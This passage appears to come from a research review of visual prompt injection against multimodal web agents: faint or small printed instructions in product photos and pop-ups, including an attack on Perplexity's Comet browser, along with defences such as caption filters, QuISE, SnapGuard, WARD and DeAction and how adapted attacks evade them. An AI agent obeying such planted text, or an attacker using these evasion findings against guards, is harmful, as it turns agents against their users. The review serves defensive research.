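| On the left | 1% | 14% | 36% |
| 8 pixels high | 7% | 5% | 76% |
| 16 pixels high | 24% | 43% | 82% |
| Third-highest of six contrast levels | 26% | 30% | 82% |
| Lowest contrast level | 0% | 0% | 77% |

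Faint text was useless against Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 but nearly as effective as bold text against Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who doesn't know which model an agent uses would therefore have to choose between keeping the text hidden and having it work on most models. The drops in effectiveness may be somewhat exaggerated if Chen and colleagues reused wording they had refined for the standard appearance.

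The effect of position is a particular problem for ATPI. GPT-5.5 obeyed a line at the top of the page in 47% of the tests and a line in the centre in none, though it could presumably read both equally well. ATPI's loss rewards text that a model copies into a caption, so it would give no advantage to text at the top.

A screenshot shrinks the seller's photo, which blurs any small print on it. Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the effect of blur on harmful requests printed in black on white. Heavy blur cut compliance from 18.0% to 0.7% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 74.5% to 26.7% on Mistral-Large-3, while moderate blur had little effect. Tilting the text by 30 degrees halved compliance on both models.

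Those tests are another reason to be cautious about similarity scores, since a search that relied on one could easily pick the worse of two good candidates. One embedding model placed moderately blurred images slightly further from the original text than tilted ones (1.162 against 1.150), yet Mistral complied with 73.5% of the blurred requests and only 37.7% of the tilted ones. Across all the distortions, compliance did tend to fall as distance grew, with correlations between −0.72 and −0.89, but much of that pattern comes from the most heavily damaged images.

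Results at a given pixel size don't carry over between experiments either. Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance stopped rising at 10 pixels in tests by Balakrishnan and colleagues, but Claude Opus 4.7's kept rising in tests by Chen and colleagues, from 9% at 10 pixels to 32% at 20. The two experiments used different models and requests, and probably different image scales.

At least one real product has read text that its user could hardly see. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, published on 21 October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib described an attack on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, using instructions in faint light-blue text on a yellow background. When a user took a screenshot of the page and asked Comet about it, the browser extracted the hidden text and passed it to its language model along with the question, and the model used the browser's tools as instructed. Chaikin and Sahib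 suspect that a separate text-recognition program read the text, but they couldn't confirm it because Comet's code isn't public. If they are right, a model's difficulty with faint print wouldn't protect such a product, because the model receives the words as ordinary text. Chaikin and Sahib demonstrated the attack but gave no success rate, and they work for Brave, which makes a competing browser.

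### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a test of AgentTypo on a model newer than the original five. The closest evidence on printed instructions comes from another comparison by Chen and colleagues, who had a language model turn each attacker's goal into a plain instruction in the style of *VPI-Bench* and printed it on the document without refining it further. These instructions produced the exact command in 0% of cases on Claude Opus 4.7, 9% on GPT-5.5 and 18% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. AgentTypo's published prompts are also mostly plain instructions or false statements, so these low rates suggest that its original wording might now do poorly. But a click on a shopping site is easier to cause than a command with several exact details, and AgentTypo-pro would revise a prompt that failed.

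*ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same VisualWebArena agent design with both old and new models. It placed instructions in the page itself, as ordinary content, pop-ups, notices or advertisements, rather than inside photos. Depending on the type, the attacks succeeded in 29% to 42% of runs on GPT-4o, but in at most 0.5% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 2.3% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. However, GLM-5V-Turbo, also a recent model (2026), was about as vulnerable as GPT-4o, with rates of 30% to 38%.

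The two resistant models could still understand and carry out such instructions. When Huang and colleagues added the attacker's instruction to the user's own request, GPT-6.1 Sol followed it in 32.5% of runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 39.8%. The models seem to have become better at ignoring instructions that come from a web page. AgentTypo's success on GPT-4o is therefore a poor guide to how well it would work on these models, particularly in the image+text setting, where most of its success came through text.

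Huang and colleagues may have underestimated what a capable attacker could do, because a small model with 9 billion parameters wrote their attacks. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports far more success with plainly visible pop-ups that looked like routine sign-in or security notices. These pop-ups led agents with defences to complete the attacker's action in about 92% of cases.

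## Defences against instructions placed in images

Li and colleagues tested one defence against AgentTypo. A small captioning model, such as Qwen2.5, checks each image on the page for a prompt, and the agent skips any image that contains one. On GPT-4o, this filter cut the attack success rate from 68% to 21%. The defence is sensible because ATPI selects text that captioning models can read, so the filter should be able to read most of it.

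But the size of the drop is puzzling. The 68% comes from the image+text setting, where the optimized wording succeeded 63% of the time through the text input alone. Skipping images should therefore have left the ASR near 63%. Perhaps the agent also dropped the skipped image's entry in the element list, which contained the attacker's words, but Li and colleagues don't say so. They also don't report how the filter affected the image-only attack.

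Li and colleagues give no results for other models or for false alarms. Product photos often contain legitimate text, such as brand names, sizes and washing instructions, and a shopping agent that skips those photos may fail at its task. They also don't explain the remaining 21%. The filter may have failed to read some of the text, or it may have read a false statement and classified it as ordinary product information. They didn't test an attacker who knows about the filter and chooses wording to evade it.

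AgentTypo reports that the filter significantly increases processing time, especially on pages with many images, but gives no figures. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, 70% of pages had more than 10 images. A self-captioning agent already describes every image once, so the filter would roughly double the number of model calls on images, though the extra calls would use a smaller model.

A perplexity filter, which flags unnatural text by measuring how improbable it is under a language model, would need less computation. Li and colleagues argue that such filters would struggle with AgentTypo because the prompt is in the image's pixels, but they didn't test one. They also overlook the captions, which turn the printed words into text that a filter could check. A better reason to expect failure is that AgentTypo's prompts are fluent sentences, not the garbled text that perplexity filters are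 designed to catch.

### Warnings, paraphrases and second opinions

Wu and colleagues tried several defences against their noise attack on a separate captioning model. Telling the agent to ignore injected instructions and trust the picture over its description didn't help, and telling it to stop as soon as it noticed a contradiction or a suspicious instruction didn't either. Having GPT-4o paraphrase the untrusted text only lowered the ASR on GPT-4o agents from 31% to 27.5%.

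The only effective defence was to have the agent's own model caption each image and use that caption instead of the existing one if the two disagreed. This cut the attack success rate (ASR) to nearly zero, but required many more model calls. It worked because the noise was tuned to mislead a different captioning model. Wu and colleagues warn that an attacker could target the agent's own captions instead, with an ASR as high as 38%.

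Comparing the two captions would probably do little against AgentTypo. Any model that can read the text in the image may copy it into its caption, and the two captions would then agree.

A second model that reviews the agent's work has a similar weakness. Wu and colleagues added an evaluator that could reject the agent's first attempt and explain what to change. The attack success rate fell from 31% to 25% when the evaluator received an unmanipulated caption, but rose to 36% when it received the manipulated one. The misled evaluator approved more of the actions the attacker wanted and sometimes steered the agent towards them.

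Training the agent's model to resist injections may be more effective. The attack on the captioning model succeeded in 67% of tasks with GPT-4V, compared with 31% with GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues guess that this is because OpenAI trained GPT-4o to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's and user's instructions take priority over text from other sources. Similar training may partly explain why GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 ignored most of the instructions on web pages in the tests by Huang and colleagues.

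### Replacing the text in the image

In 2023 Azuma and Matsui developed Defense-Prefix for CLIP, which puts a learned token before each candidate label to make the model less sensitive to writing in the picture. When Lu and colleagues tested it, it corrected 39.3% of the errors that false labels had caused. But it needs a fixed list of candidate labels, which a web agent doesn't have.

Lu and colleagues' own method, QuISE, works with closed models because it changes only the picture. They first compared ways of altering the misleading text in 600 images. Blurring, fading, shrinking or rotating it, or changing its font, raised accuracy from 57.1% to only 64.6% on average. Changing or removing its meaning raised accuracy to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% for images without an attack. QuISE therefore replaces the words:

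1. The model lists the text in the image, and a text-recognition program locates it.
2. The model picks out any text that might affect its answer to the user's question.
3. QuISE makes two copies of the image and replaces that text with different words in each. The new words have nothing to do with the question or the picture.
4. The model answers the question for both copies. If the answers match, QuISE uses that answer, and otherwise it keeps the answer for the original image.

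The last step protects legitimate text. If the question is about a price tag, replacing the price should produce two different or unusable answers, so QuISE falls back on the original.

Lu and colleagues tested QuISE on four models with 8,558 attacked images each. It corrected between 67.9% and 75.0% of the errors the attacks caused, and spoiled at most 1.1% of the answers that had been right despite the attack. A defence that only prompted the model to look for suspicious text first corrected at most 29.2%. Despite QuISE's safeguard for honest text, Qwen2.5-VL kept only about 80% of its usual score on ordinary questions that required reading text in an image. That would be a serious loss for an agent that has to read labels and price tags.

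These tests used misleading labels and single questions, not instructions to agents. QuISE might help against a false email address on a photo of a phone, because the address is relevant to the user's question and the listing still contains the correct one. An instruction to put the phone in the cart is harder to handle, because the model might not recognize it as relevant to the question. There may also be no answer to compare, so developers would have to compare the agent's next actions instead.

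### Detecting an attack on the page

A detector tries to recognize the attack and stop the agent before it acts. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, built one that needs only a screenshot and no large model. It makes two checks. The first calculates how much the sharpness of edges varies across the screenshot:

φ(x) = E[‖∇x‖²] − (E[‖∇x‖])²

Here ∇x is the change in brightness around a pixel, and E is the average over all pixels. SnapGuard treats an unusually low φ as suspicious because Du and colleagues found that attacks tend to make a page look smoother. The second check extracts text from the original screenshot and from a copy with near-white areas inverted to bring out pale print. It then searches that text for requests to click, follow a link, enter a password or disregard earlier instructions.

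Du and colleagues tested detectors on eight kinds of attack, using data from *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detectors that protect web agents. SnapGuard caught 66% of the attacks and flagged 9% of the harmless images, taking 1.81 seconds per image. GPT-4o, prompted to act as a detector, caught 55% with no false alarms but took 14.5 seconds. The best of five detectors designed for typed text caught 29%, even after a separate program had extracted the words from the images.

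SnapGuard was weaker on VWA-Adv than its averages suggest. The doctored product pictures in VWA-Adv contain noise, not text. SnapGuard caught 75% of the attacks when given the pictures themselves, but only 13% when given screenshots. It also flagged 14% of harmless screenshots, so its alarms on the VWA-Adv screenshots were no better than chance. That false-alarm rate would also make the detector hard to use. If the errors were independent, an agent that viewed 10 harmless pages would have a 78% chance of at least one false alarm.

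AgentTypo's small text would probably have little effect on the first check, because it changes only a small part of the screenshot. The second could catch a printed command, but a false price or email address need not contain any of the phrases it looks for. WAInjectBench found a similar pattern among other detectors. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, some detectors recognized explicit instructions and visible changes to an image but largely missed attacks with no explicit instructions or with changes too faint to see.

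In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two small guard models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, that use the user's task, the screenshot and the page's HTML to judge whether the page is malicious. The training data contained about 177,000 examples, roughly half of them attacks. The guard runs alongside the agent and finishes before the agent has chosen an action, so it adds no delay.

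Both models caught every attack in four outside test sets, including *VPI-Bench*, which some of the same researchers had built. They also raised few false alarms. The larger model flagged 0.25% of 7,605 steps by a GPT-4o agent doing ordinary tasks.

But a guard reads the same page as the agent, so an attacker can also write instructions for the guard. After the first stage of training, the larger model caught only 17.3% of *VPI-Bench* attacks when both the HTML and the screenshot also contained a message meant to mislead it. After further training, which included 10,500 attacks with such messages, it caught all of these *VPI-Bench* attacks.

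WARD's training attacks appeared in banners, pop-ups, chat messages, product descriptions and similar parts of a page, but not in the photos. Cao and colleagues also didn't test WARD on VWA-Adv, so its perfect scores may not carry over to small text in a seller's photo.

### Checking each action

*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents another defence, DeAction, which intercepts every action the agent proposes before the computer carries it out. A language model first makes a quick check and approves actions that are clearly needed for the user's task. For any other action, it looks for planted instructions in the screenshot, works out what the action would do, predicts the consequences and compares them with the user's request. If the action doesn't fit, DeAction explains the problem to the agent, which then proposes another action.

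This could stop some attacks even if the guard misses the words printed in the image. For example, if the user asked only for a seller's email address, adding the phone to the cart would be suspicious.

Ning and colleagues tested DeAction on 2,264 human-labelled actions, 1,000 of which didn't serve the user's task. With GPT-5.1 Thinking as the guard, DeAction caught 76.8% of the unwanted actions, and 89.9% of the actions it flagged were in fact unwanted. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 82.8%, compared with 66.9% for the better of two earlier methods. When used to protect running agents, DeAction reduced attack success by more than 90% without making the agents worse at ordinary tasks.

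DeAction is less suited to the other half of AgentTypo's goals, planting false information. An agent that reports a false email address is doing what the user asked, and only the content of the answer is wrong. DeAction would have to detect that the address came from text printed on the photo and contradicts the listing. The same problem arises when a user asks the agent to choose a product and the printed text promotes one of the candidates, since choosing that product is a plausible way to complete the task.

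### Attacks adapted to the defence

Most of these results come from fixed attacks whose designers didn't take the defence into account. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested several of the defences on AdaptiveVPI, their benchmark of pop-ups that look like routine notices. The table gives the share of runs in which a browser agent using Qwen3-VL-8B completed the attacker's action. The first column of results is for *VPI-Bench* pop-ups, which state the harmful request openly.

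| Defence | *VPI-Bench* pop-ups | AdaptiveVPI, fixed | AdaptiveVPI, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 89.3% | Not applicable |
| Warning prompt from *VPI-Bench* | 35.1% | 89.4% | 96.7% |
| SnapGuard | 0% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| WARD, 2 billion parameters | 0% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| DeAction | 0% | 70.4% | 74.1% |

Defences that had stopped fixed attacks mostly failed against adapted ones. WARD had already failed on AdaptiveVPI's fixed pop-ups, so it was mainly weak against less explicit attacks rather than against attackers who knew how it worked. SnapGuard did much better on those pop-ups, but partly by luck, since screenshot features unrelated to the attack triggered nearly all its alarms.

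Zhang and colleagues then retrained WARD on their attack pages. The retrained guard stopped all the attacks, but it also flagged many pop-ups that looked the same but carried legitimate notices. The false-alarm rate rose from 1.1% to 76.7% for browser agents and to 38.9% for computer-use agents. The guard may have learned to recognize the pop-ups' appearance more than their purpose. Zhang and colleagues compare its result with the original guard's on the fixed pages, so it isn't evidence that the retrained guard would withstand a newly adapted attack.

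DeAction also interrupted harmless work. On ordinary pages, half of which had a cookie banner, it raised an alarm in 43 of 60 runs with the browser agent and 5 of 60 with the computer-use agent. Zhang and colleagues ran it with Qwen3-VL-8B, which is much smaller than GPT-5.1 Thinking. The smaller model may explain some of the false alarms and missed attacks.

AdaptiveVPI tests only pop-ups, and its agents ran on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. The failure rates may be quite different for larger models or for text in a seller's pictures.
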